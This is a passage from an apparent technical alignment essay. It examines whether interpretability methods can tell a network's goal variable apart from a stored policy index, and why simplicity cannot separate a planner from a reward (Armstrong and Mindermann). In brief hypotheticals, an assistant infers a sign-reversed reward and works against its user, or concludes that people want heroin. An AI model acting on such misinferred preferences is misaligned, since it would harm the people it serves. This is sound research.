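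That second possibility is the main drawback of the restriction. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation vector and its position in the vector's length, so no rotation separates the two. But they know of no pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation for a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is some reason to expect that the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

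Requiring the map to be linear still doesn't remove every false match. In their later paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues imagine an exact copy of an English language model with one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can still combine it with the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swapping the value of this combination then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

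They prove that this works whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, such as men and women, another direction controls the output, and the activations within each group are close enough together along the first direction. To see why, suppose that source and base differ by d along the first direction, and that the swap shifts the activations by c × d along the second. The shift must be large enough to change the verb when the two inputs belong to different groups, but too small to change it when they belong to the same group. If the groups are tight enough, some value of c meets both requirements.

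They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. Rotations alone weren't reliably enough for the false carry and verb variables, but rotations plus a free linear map of just two coordinates were. The false variables could be recognized by their geometry, because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up.

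Researchers disagree about whether such matches are always mistakes. In an earlier debate, critics used the term "interpretability illusion" for swaps that combine a direction with no effect on the output and one that is normally dormant. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the critics' definition. The case with the extra neuron is harder to defend because that neuron does nothing by construction.

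Other researchers have looked for different limits:

- *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance. It keeps some of the network's original activations and swaps them directly, which leaves nothing to learn. But this is close to the identity map, which generally did worst in the tests on hierarchical equality, so it may miss variables that are spread over many neurons.
- *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) concerns swaps that put a network into states it doesn't normally reach. The map in the theorem depends on such states. Checking for unusual activations might expose many bad maps, but probably not all, because the activations that trigger an answer can lie extremely close to those of an ordinary run with the same answer.
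- *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the high-level variables from established linguistic rules. This reduces the number of algorithms that researchers might try, but an unrestricted map could still match a network to any of them.

### The value map remains free

All of this concerns the alignment map, but a relabelled goal uses freedom in the value map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formally distinguishes the two. An abstraction divides the network's variables into blocks, one for each high-level variable, and uses a function for each block to turn its contents into a high-level value. The alignment map determines what the blocks are made of, and these functions make up the value map. Each function only has to be able to produce every value of its high-level variable, so the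 values can be policies instead of cells on a grid.

Suppose a network on the grid stores the target's column and row as two numbers, and we find them with a rotation. One value map sends the pair (3, 5) to the cell (3, 5). Another sends it to the complete policy for reaching that cell, with an action for every position in every layout. The alignment map and the score are the same in both cases because, as Sutter and colleagues note, the standard search mostly doesn't depend on the value map.

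A network with 25 stored policy tables also passes the linear test on the layouts that the tables cover. If a few neurons hold only its policy index and carry all of the instruction's influence, even the identity map is enough to pass. Limiting the alignment map's complexity doesn't rule out this network, because the complexity is inside the network itself. Generalisation tests might reveal the tables, but they can't determine what to call the goal variable of a network that actually finds routes.

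We could try requiring the value map to be linear as well. If the target is stored as a column and a row, this would exclude the policy. An agent on (3, 3) stays put only if its target is (3, 3), so part of the value map would have to give 1 for that target and 0 for all others. But (3, 3) lies halfway between (2, 3) and (4, 3), and a linear function that gives 0 for both must give 0 for (3, 3) too.

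The target's mirror image would still be allowed, since it only replaces the row r with 6 − r. The policy is also still allowed if the network has a separate neuron for each of the 25 targets, because a weighted sum can attach any table to each neuron.

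## Limits on how much a goal variable can hold

The simplest way to keep a goal variable from holding a complete policy is to cap its size, but a cap can exclude one encoding of the policy and still allow another. On the grid with a single wall, any cap between 5 and 58 bits excludes the policy table but not the policy index, which is as small as a target cell. Lowering the cap doesn't help, because the smallest variable that still produces the right behaviour is itself a policy index.

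### Bits, neurons and information

The capacity of a site, in bits, is log₂ of the number of its values that have different effects on the rest of the network. Five neurons that are each either on or off have 32 possible values and a capacity of 5 bits. That's enough to specify one of 25 target cells but not to store a policy table.

How much a goal variable can hold depends on the values its neurons can take as well as on the number of neurons. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how to store a dataset in one number between 0 and 1. He writes each data point in binary, joins the digits into one string, and puts the string after the binary point. Doubling the number and dropping the whole part shifts the string by one place, so repeating this enough times brings any data point to the front. For 50 data points of 8 bits each, the number needs 400 bits of precision,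 or about 120 decimal digits. A single neuron could hold the 58-bit policy table in the same way if it were precise enough. One standard 32-bit number is too small for the table, but two have room in principle. By contrast, 25 neurons hold only 4.6 bits if exactly one is on at a time. A cap on capacity therefore has to limit precision as well as the number of neurons, for example by rounding the activations or adding noise.

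Capacity also differs from the information that a site carries. Mutual information measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. If the instructions name the 25 cells equally often, a site that depends only on the instruction can carry at most 4.6 bits about it, even if it stores an action for every cell, because only 25 of the possible tables ever occur. A penalty on mutual information is therefore the same for the policy table and the target cell, and only a limit on capacity excludes the table.

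Such a limit is easy to set when the layout varies. Connecting all the cells requires at least 24 open passages, and 557,568,000 layouts do it with exactly 24. A table covering only these layouts takes about 32 billion bits, while a target cell still takes 4.6 bits.

### The smallest variable that works

Suppose the site meets both conditions for passing every swap, so its value depends only on the instruction and the action is r(z(i), x). If two instructions i and j give the site the same value, then

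r(z(i), x) = r(z(j), x) for every x, so π(i) = π(j).

The site must therefore take different values for any two instructions that lead to different policies. Instructions that lead to the same policy can share a value, since no action depends on the difference between them. The smallest site that works has exactly one value for each policy, which makes it a policy index.

Statisticians call this a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if it keeps everything relevant to a prediction, and minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. *Computational Mechanics* proves that the internal states it assigns to a process are minimal in this sense. This proof is needed to treat the information in the states as the amount of memory the process stores, because otherwise anyone could add needless detail to the states without changing the observations. In a goal variable,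 though, the detail that compression removes may be part of the goal.

For example, suppose the agent always stands on (3, 3) in the layout with a single wall above it. The 25 targets then fall into four groups:

| Action | Targets | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| stay | (3, 3) | 1 |
| down | all of rows 1 and 2 | 10 |
| left | columns 1 and 2 in row 3, columns 1 to 3 in rows 4 and 5 | 8 |
| right | columns 4 and 5 in rows 3 to 5 | 6 |

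A site with four values, or 2 bits, is enough to choose the right action every time. But it can't distinguish (1, 1) from (5, 2), so it hardly counts as a target.

### Adding situations splits the groups

Adding layouts splits these groups. In the original layout, the agent goes down to reach either (3, 2) or (3, 1). If three more walls leave (3, 2) open only towards (3, 3), the agent still goes down to reach (3, 2) but has to go left to reach (3, 1), so a site that merges these two targets no longer works.

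For any two targets, some layout separates them in this way. If neither target is (3, 3), there are always two routes from (3, 3), one to each target, that share only their starting cell. Walls can make these the only routes, so the first steps differ. With every layout included, the four groups therefore split into 25, one for each target. Grouping the instructions by target is then the same as grouping them by policy.

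Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have found the same effect. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent might value only x, or might also value another square y a little, and both explanations predict the same policy in that maze. Moving the walls can show that the agent does value y, and even that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In tests on 10 by 10 mazes where the highest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

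New environments can't fully determine the rewards, because multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policies are best. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent's own rewards add to those of known tasks, and in that setting only the added constant remains undetermined. Neither ambiguity matters much, because both concern only the units in which the rewards are written.

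A more practical problem is that a goal variable compressed on only a few layouts could lose distinctions that the agent needs on others. Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, measure how much two goals differ by comparing the actions they require, averaged over all starting states. They warn that using only a subset of states can miss differences that appear elsewhere.

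The groups can also become finer than the goals. Suppose an instruction can name a cell in English or in French, and the agent breaks ties towards the left for English and towards the right for French. The policy then depends on the language even when the target is the same, so the smallest site has to store the language too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) rules out such schemes by assuming that the policy depends only on which actions are optimal, but a trained network needn't satisfy this assumption.

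When the groups do match, we can't tell from the label alone whether it names a goal or a policy. Forward-backward representations, a method for training agents that can handle many reward functions, are an explicit example. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method condenses a reward function into a vector z, and the same z selects a policy. Training pushes each policy to be optimal for the reward that its z encodes, a condition that *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) states formally. Since z is both a compressed reward and a policy index, finding out whether the network plans requires looking at what it does with z.

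### Enough for value, enough for action

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, study what a compressed goal has to retain. In their systems, one network proposes a nearby subgoal and another chooses the actions to reach it. The second network receives a compact representation of the subgoal. Write S for the situation, G for the goal, A for the optimal action and Z for the representation. Z is action-sufficient if

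I(A; G | S, Z) = 0.

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information the goal adds about the action once S and Z are known. If it is above zero, no policy that sees only S and Z can match the optimal one, however much data it learns from.

Many earlier methods trained the representation to predict the value V instead, which in these tasks depends on how many steps away the goal is. Z is value-sufficient if I(V; G | S, Z) = 0. Hyeon and colleagues prove that value sufficiency doesn't guarantee action sufficiency. On a number line, for example, the goals one step to the left and one step to the right have the same value but need opposite actions. A representation that stores only the distance predicts the value perfectly but doesn't determine which way to move.

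They tested this on a 4 by 4 grid where an agent moves two cubes, which is small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Here is how much information four representations were missing:

| What the representation keeps | Missing about action | Missing about value |
|---|---|---|
| full relative positions | 0 | 0 |
| directions only | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| distances only | 0.08 | 0 |
| value only | 0.23 | 0 |

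Across 2,000 other randomly generated representations, success depended much more on how much information was missing about the action than about the value.

The difference was large in simulated robot tasks too. When the team replaced a value-trained representation with one trained to predict actions, success rose from 16% to 41% with three cubes and from 1% to 28% with four. Both representations had ten dimensions, so the gain came from the information they kept rather than their size. Giving the network the uncompressed subgoal led to only 23% success with three cubes, probably because irrelevant details made subgoals harder to propose.

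These results don't show that an action-sufficient representation is a goal. Hyeon and colleagues allow Z to depend on the situation, so Z could be just the next action. On the grid with five actions, that takes at most 2.3 bits, though it would fail the swap test. If the network can recompute the variable at every step, compression can reduce it to a single action, so compression leads to a policy index only if the variable has to stay the same while the situation changes.

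*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) tested such compression earlier by penalising agents for how much information about the goal passed through a variable computed from the goal and the situation. The agents learned default behaviour that served many goals, and they used goal information mainly at junctions where the goals required different moves. After training on mazes with two rooms, they solved nearly all mazes with ten small rooms, while agents without the penalty solved fewer than half. Limiting information can therefore improve generalisation even if the variable holds no more than the next step requires.

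The amount of goal information an agent needs also depends on its training. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) proves that, under the standard way of labelling recorded behaviour with goals, a more distant goal is never more informative about the next action and is often less so. If a robot can place three objects in six different orders, knowing the final arrangement helps little in predicting which object it picked up first. Networks trained on distant goals became less sensitive to goals in general, including nearby ones, and the effect was strongest in networks that learned purely by imitation. So if a site carries little goal information, the cause may be distant training goals rather than the absence of a goal variable.

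Value is a better guide when the representation has to depend on the goal alone. Suppose the value is zero only when the agent is at its goal. If two goals shared a representation, the value at the first goal would be zero for both, so they would be the same goal. Hyeon and colleagues conclude that any such representation must keep every goal distinct, which they see as a drawback because it would also have to preserve irrelevant details of a goal image.

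*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) avoids that problem by defining success by the underlying state rather than the image. It represents a goal by its distance from every state and proves that these distances are enough for an optimal policy. Two images of the same underlying state get the same list of distances.

The exact content of this list may matter less than having a distinct label for each goal. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) computed the distances exactly in simulated mazes, then corrupted them with noise that stayed fixed throughout training. On one large maze, none of 16 corrupted versions changed the success rate by more than 7.6 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Yet adding features that described the agent's own position raised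 success in that maze from 32% to 84% with one training method.

This result can be reconciled with the cube results because Hyeon and colleagues' poor representations merged goals that needed different actions. With fixed noise, each target almost certainly kept its own code, and the network could learn how to act on it. This fits the idea that the goal variable serves as a label and the rest of the network does most of the computation that determines the actions.

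### Goals that need many bits

A cap can also exclude real goals. Suppose an instruction ranks all 25 cells from most to least preferred, and the situation includes a list of cells where the agent may stop. The agent heads for the highest-ranked cell on the list. Any two different rankings put some pair of cells in opposite orders, so the agent behaves differently under them when the list contains only that pair. Each ranking therefore gives a different policy. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings, so the goal variable needs at least 84 bits if every ranking is possible.

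This ranking is an ordinary preference, but it takes more space than the 58-bit policy table for the original task, and no encoding can make it smaller. Any size limit that excludes the table therefore also excludes the ranking.

The list of distances that Park and colleagues propose is also hard to classify. In the layout with a single wall, distances run from 0 to 8, so writing down all 25 takes about 79 bits. The agent only has to move to the neighbouring cell with the smallest number, so it has little left to plan. It's debatable whether the list is a goal or a partly finished plan, and we can't settle this from its size.

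A reward function can encode a policy without changing size. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers agents that choose actions at random but favour those with higher value. The logarithm of such an agent's action probabilities is a reward function that reproduces its behaviour. A table with one number for each state and action could therefore contain either preferences or the policy, and limiting its size would not distinguish between them.

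A cap works better if the test covers so many situations that a policy table would be far larger than any plausible goal. The ranking task has 33,554,431 possible lists of permitted cells, so a policy table would take almost 2 billion bits even for one layout. A cap of 100 bits allows the ranking but excludes the table, though the same cap would have allowed the table in the original task.

An 84-bit policy index still fits under this cap, and no experiment on the goal variable alone could distinguish it from a ranking. But the planner's size rules out a lookup, because the planner would need to store about 1.6 × 10²⁵ policies, more than any real network can hold.

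## Description length and the planner-reward problem

We could prefer the goal and planner that take the fewest bits in total, instead of capping the goal variable alone. Armstrong and Mindermann examined this remedy for the closely related problem of working out what people want from what they do, and concluded that it doesn't work.

### Measuring length with programs

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it under a given coding scheme. Different schemes give different lengths. The policy table for reaching (3, 5) in the layout with a single wall takes 58 bits if every cell gets its own entry. But 19 of the 25 entries are "up", so we could name "up" as the default and list the six exceptions, which takes about 47 bits.

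Kolmogorov complexity, written K, avoids this choice by allowing every scheme that a program can carry out. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object, however long the program takes to run. For large, regular objects, K can be tiny compared with the object. The policy for reaching (3, 5) in all 557,568,000 layouts with exactly 24 open passages takes about 32 billion bits as a table. A program that finds the route from every cell in each of these layouts and prints the first step would probably fit in 1,000 characters, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is probably at most 8,000 bits.

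The length still depends on the programming language. However, a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another, so for any two languages L and M there is a constant c such that

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The constant is the same for every object, but it can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which "0" stands for a favourite explanation and every rival needs an extremely long program. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

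Another limitation is that no program can compute K for every object. The length of any program that outputs the table is an upper limit on K, but no general method can determine whether a shorter program exists.

### Splitting a person's policy in two

Engineers often try to learn a reward function from human behaviour instead of writing one by hand. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it usually assumes that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Learning the reward therefore also requires learning the planner, which includes all of the person's biases.

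Here π is the person's policy, R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1, and p is a planner. The pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching the person for longer can't help.

The first half of their Theorem 1 is the result about planners that ignore their goal. For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The second half, which is true by definition, is that if a planner can produce a given policy, some reward function makes it do so. Together, the two halves mean that behaviour rules out no reward function and hardly any planners.

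This is a problem for anyone building an assistant that acts on the reward it infers. The assistant's regret is how much less reward its policy earns than the best possible policy would. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Behaviour can't exclude that reward function, so even a perfect observer can't rule out regret that high.

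Impossibility results like this usually stop applying once we assume that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones. For example, countless rules fit any finite list of observations, but most are much longer than the one we would naturally choose. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a preference for short descriptions would also identify the right planner and reward.

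### Three degenerate pairs

A degenerate pair reproduces a policy trivially. Lemma 6 gives three that work for any policy π:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | The agent according to this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | outputs π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | wants nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for the others | always does exactly what it wants |
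| (−p_g, −R_π) | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for the others | always does what it wants least |

An agent at (3, 3) is heading for (3, 5), but the way up is blocked and its policy is to go left. The reward function R_π gives 1 for "left" and 0 for the other four actions, so the greedy planner p_g goes left too. If the signs are reversed, "left" is worth −1 and the other actions 0, so a planner that picks the lowest reward also goes left. None of the three planner-reward pairs includes the target cell.

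The second pair is a relabelled policy, with the policy table written as rewards and the greedy planner in the role of "apply".

We can build all three pairs from any other compatible pair (p, R) in a few steps. Applying p to R gives π. For the first pair, we turn π into a planner that ignores its input and pair it with a reward of zero. For the second, we turn π into R_π and add the greedy planner. For the third, we do the same and then reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward. Each step takes only a short program in an ordinary programming language. Even the greedy planner is little more than a loop that compares each reward with the best one so far.

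### Why total length can't reject a relabelling

Any program that outputs a planner and a goal becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply one to the other. So for every compatible pair,

K(π) ≤ K(planner, goal) + c₁.

In the other direction, any program that outputs the policy becomes a program for a relabelled pair if we put "apply" in front of the result:

K(apply, π) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

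Together these give

K(apply, π) ≤ K(planner, goal) + c₁ + c₂.

The constants depend on the language but not on the policy, the planner or the goal, so the relabelled pair is at most a constant longer than the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann state this for all three degenerate pairs in Proposition 7. They call a language c-reasonable if none of their constructions adds more than c bits to any pair, and they rely on intuition to judge how low c has to be.

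On the grid with 557,568,000 layouts, a route-finding planner and a target cell together take about 8,000 bits. Relabeling them makes the policy that this program produces the goal, and makes "apply" the planner. The extra instructions might take 100 bits. The size of the policy's full table doesn't affect K, which measures only the length of the program that generates the table.

The bound doesn't limit how much longer a compatible pair can be than the policy, because the planner can contain any amount of detail that the policy doesn't reveal. Penalizing length can therefore put the pair we want at a large disadvantage, while the relabelled pair's disadvantage is no more than the constant.

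A constant difference in description length can still matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, 100 extra bits make it about 10³⁰ times less likely, so a degenerate pair can be near the minimum length and still be far less probable than the shortest explanation. But a 100-bit advantage could disappear in a slightly different language, such as one that by default treats every output as a policy to apply. A reviewer of an early version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper raised the related concern that the degenerate pairs belonged to a set of short explanations whose size grew exponentially with the constant, and that the draft gave no upper limit for the constant.

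Proposition 8 concerns the person's own reward function with its sign reversed. Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the reversed pair is also compatible. Reversing both parts takes only a few more bits, and reversing them again restores the original, so neither pair can be more than a constant longer than the other. On the grid, the reward for reaching (3, 5) becomes a penalty, and the planner becomes one that seeks out penalties. This is the most worrying of the alternatives for anyone building an assistant. An assistant that maximises a reward of zero has no reason to do anything in particular, but one that maximises −R works directly against the person it is supposed to help.

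Armstrong and Mindermann also considered limiting the complexity of just one component. This fails because the first degenerate pair has a trivial reward and the other two have a trivial planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a pair whose planner ignores the reward in some states and follows R_π in the rest. Such a pair can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

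### Whether the intended pair is longer

The intended pair is the one that matches our judgements about what the person wants and where they go wrong. Proposition 7 doesn't establish how long this pair's description is, and if it were the shortest, a preference for short descriptions would still find it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum. They argue for this but don't prove it, because a proof would require a formal definition of "reasonable", and such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

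The first of their three arguments is that a reasonable pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. From the planner and the reward, we can calculate how far the person falls short of the best policy in every state. For example, the pair has to account for the influence of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, and also for why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and by how much.

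The second argument is that the policy doesn't already contain this detail, because people who see the same behaviour judge it differently. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices in a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. So choosing one planner-reward pair requires many decisions that the policy doesn't determine.

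*Preferences and biases, the information argument* summarises this as the claim that preferences and biases together contain more information than the full policy. A commenter doubted the claim because human behaviour also contains a lot of information. But all of that behaviour can be explained without any biases by assuming that people always do exactly what they want.

The third argument is that philosophers, economists and, more recently, machine learning researchers have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

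The intended pair could still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour applies the intended planner p to the intended reward R. The degenerate pairs need the policy, so their shortest programs would have to include p and R plus some extra instructions. The intended pair would then have a slightly shorter program than the degenerate pairs. This could be true even if the intended pair were enormously complex, because a person's policy is enormously complex too.

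Even if a planner-reward pair contains more information than its policy, its shortest description need not be longer. Many programs generate the same policy, so any particular program contains information that the policy doesn't, namely which program it is. This is true even of the shortest program, whose length is K(π) by definition.

The long history of failure to find a practical method is also weak evidence, because it reveals little about Kolmogorov complexity. If the shortest program consists of the intended planner and reward, anyone who knew its length could run all programs of that length in parallel until one printed the policy, then read off its two parts. This method is short to describe, but nobody could ever carry it out. The disagreement between people is harder to dismiss, because if two cultures split the same policy in very different ways, at most one of their versions can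 be the shortest.

The answer can also depend on how many situations the policy covers. With only one layout on the grid, the policy table takes 58 bits and a route-finding program takes thousands, so the intended pair is far from the shortest and the equivalent of Conjecture 9 is true. With 557,568,000 layouts, the route-finding program may well be close to the shortest, which would make the equivalent false. People act in a huge variety of situations, which ought to favour compact explanations of their behaviour, but the shortest program for a human might be a simulation of neurons, or something else with many interacting parts, none of which is clearly a reward.

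### Functions and mechanisms

In this problem, Kolmogorov complexity is a property of functions, and it doesn't depend on how any particular machine computes them. For example, a table listing a winning move for every chess position that has one would be too large for any computer to store. But a short program could generate it by searching every possible continuation of every position, given an enormous amount of time. Since Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, the table's complexity is at most the length of this program. A player who looked up each move in the table and a player who searched for it would follow the same policy, so the policy's Kolmogorov complexity would be the same in both cases.

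The same is true of the grid. Storing routes in a network doesn't increase its K, because the table of routes can be compressed to the program that would generate it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's planners are also functions, so two planners that turn the same rewards into the same policies count as the same planner, even if one searches and the other looks up the answer. Their theorems therefore can't distinguish planning from looking up a stored plan. In an appendix, they argue that their result still holds if running time is counted as well as length.

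Another appendix gives an example in which the mechanism does matter. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She might want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be calling because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead to the same action.

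Alice's algorithm could show which is true. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. If Alice uses the first, she seems to want money, and if she uses the second, she seems to want Bob. We could also find out by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows what Bob is holding. But reading her preferences from the algorithm works only if variables with names like "probability of winning" contain what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain or a neural network don't come with names.

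### The comparison with physics

The argument that short descriptions can't identify preferences seems to apply to the laws of nature too, yet most people wouldn't conclude that simplicity is no guide to those laws. Physical laws turn the initial conditions of the universe into its history, much as a planner turns a reward into a policy. There are also degenerate pairs of laws and initial conditions. The initial conditions could be empty while the only law is that this exact history happens, or the initial conditions could be the whole history while the laws do nothing. By the same reasoning as before, these pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest one. The three arguments for Conjecture 9 also carry over, because the real laws are complex, they contain information about what would have happened under other conditions, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without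 finishing.

One response is that choosing between theories with identical predictions matters less in physics than it does for preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Because the two theories make the same predictions, no observation could favour one over the other, and it makes no difference which one people use for predictions. But two explanations that predict the same behaviour can contain different preferences, and building an AI to maximise one set rather than the other can lead to very different results.

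A comment on that post gives two examples. An AI could infer that a person who drinks coffee every morning doesn't want it and drinks it only because of some limitation. It could also infer that people want heroin, since those who try it act as though they do, and that everyone else avoids it by mistake. Either inference fits everything people do, given a suitable theory of human irrationality.

However, besides making predictions, physicists want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and degenerate laws give useless answers. If the only law is that this exact history happens, a heavier moon would have made no difference to the tides. So the right division into laws and conditions matters in physics too, although mistakes about preferences may be more dangerous.

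A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that physicists can observe the same laws acting on many different starting conditions. A person supplies only one complete policy, and nobody can observe the same planner with a different reward. Neural networks are more like physics in this respect, because researchers can change the instruction, or overwrite the supposed goal variable, and watch what the rest of the network does. One description of the planner can then serve many goals, so its length is counted only once.

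Sceptics also point out that a huge number of planner-reward pairs may have roughly the same length, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence for the right one to be the shortest. But many of these pairs are just the right one with something added, such as two minus signs. Every addition makes the description longer, so a search for the shortest pair would never choose them. This reply is convincing if the right pair is the simplest thing from which to build the others. That seems plausible for a network that computes routes to a target, but much less so for people, who may have nothing in their heads that works like a reward function.

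A commenter called Veedrac made a similar point about Proposition 8. Even if simplicity can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), it might still distinguish a physical person who is good at pursuing good outcomes from one who is bad at pursuing bad ones. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about a person.

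Armstrong compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong instead wants to find out a person's preferences so that someone can satisfy them. People infer each other's preferences easily because they use their own minds as a model for others, which also helps them predict what others will do. But an agent without this ability would find human-like explanations complicated. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that people are fully rational.

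This argument is more persuasive about the word "preference" than about the mechanism behind it. If a network on the grid chooses its moves by comparing distances to the target, we can call the distances costs that the planner minimises, or reverse the sign and call them rewards that it maximises. Both descriptions fit the network equally well. But whether the network calculates distances or only looks up a stored action doesn't depend on how we interpret it.

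### Would access to the internals help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation can't supply. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many of these might be necessary. He expects each variable that a simple method extracts from a person's policy to be a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. A simple method that could separate the three would already have solved the problem.

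In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as a case that shows a particular bias. From these the algorithm learns roughly what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and other human writing. Without the labels, the algorithm would treat the same writing only as more behaviour to predict.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks, for instance, that letting irrelevant numbers influence prices is formally very close to a matter of taste. Feelings about moral purity seem to reuse parts of the emotion of disgust. An algorithm might then agree with people on every labelled case and go badly wrong elsewhere. Making the algorithm more intelligent wouldn't fix this, because the categories would be poorly defined.

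Steven Byrnes asked in the comments whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong answers in the second part of *Learning human preferences* by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy. White-box knowledge also includes the algorithm that produces the policy. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" to the parts of the algorithm.

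Many algorithms produce the same policy, so observing an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal which one it uses. Armstrong considers simplicity very effective for choosing among them. That is reasonable if the aim is to model the behaviour well, but the agent may not use the simplest algorithm. If a network stores its routes for millions of layouts, the simplest algorithm with the same behaviour would be a route-finding program, and only someone who looked inside the network would find the stored routes. So access to the internals does help determine whether a network plans.

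An algorithm's structure does not determine how its parts should be labeled. Armstrong imagines an algorithm with three modules, where observations feed into "beliefs" and "preferences", which both feed into an "action selector". If we erase the labels, nothing in the diagram prevents us from swapping the first two, or even calling one of the modules "tuna". Requiring the labels to fit a particular diagram excludes a few silly choices but still allows the degenerate ones.

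For example, "beliefs" and "preferences" could shrink to wires that pass information along, while the "action selector" takes in the rest of the agent. This is close to the first degenerate pair, whose planner does everything and whose reward is empty. Alternatively, "preferences" could take up nearly the whole agent, with a tiny selector attached, as in the second and third pairs. Armstrong argues that simplicity will tend to favour such labellings, because we don't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

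A commenter objected that dividing a program into modules usually makes it shorter. A description of a hockey game, for example, is shorter if it separates each team's aims from the rest of its strategy, because only the aims have to change when the teams switch ends. Armstrong replied that the best division for shortening a program probably isn't the best for isolating preferences. He argued that people find the hockey example natural because they already understand other minds, and that an AI without that understanding might divide things differently. But he agreed that the question was worth testing empirically.

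Another commenter suggested that an agent might have no module for preferences. Its preferences might be something that only an observer calculates, as a function of many internal quantities. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might be a natural category once someone had defined them well enough.

He proposes making the definition more demanding. For instance, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, so new observations should affect them less. When the agent is human, we can add that red faces and shouting usually mean anger, or that a sudden change in preferences often accompanies a personal crisis. Each requirement excludes more degenerate labellings, until ideally only something that is clearly a preference fits. But people have to supply the requirements, because even complete knowledge of the algorithm doesn't include them.

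For a network on the grid, some of these requirements are easy to state. We might require that the goal variable keep its value while the agent moves, and that the planner calculate distances to the target. A researcher with access to the network can check whether it meets each requirement, but must first decide that a goal and a planner should have these properties.

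## Charging for computation as well as length

Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish an agent that looks up its routes from one that finds them, because it ignores how much computation a program does. A measure that also counted time and memory could tell them apart. On the grid, reading one entry of the 32-billion-bit table for reaching (3, 5) is almost instant, while the 8,000-bit route-finding program has to search at every move.

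### Pricing time in bits

A standard way to combine the two is Levin's Kt complexity:

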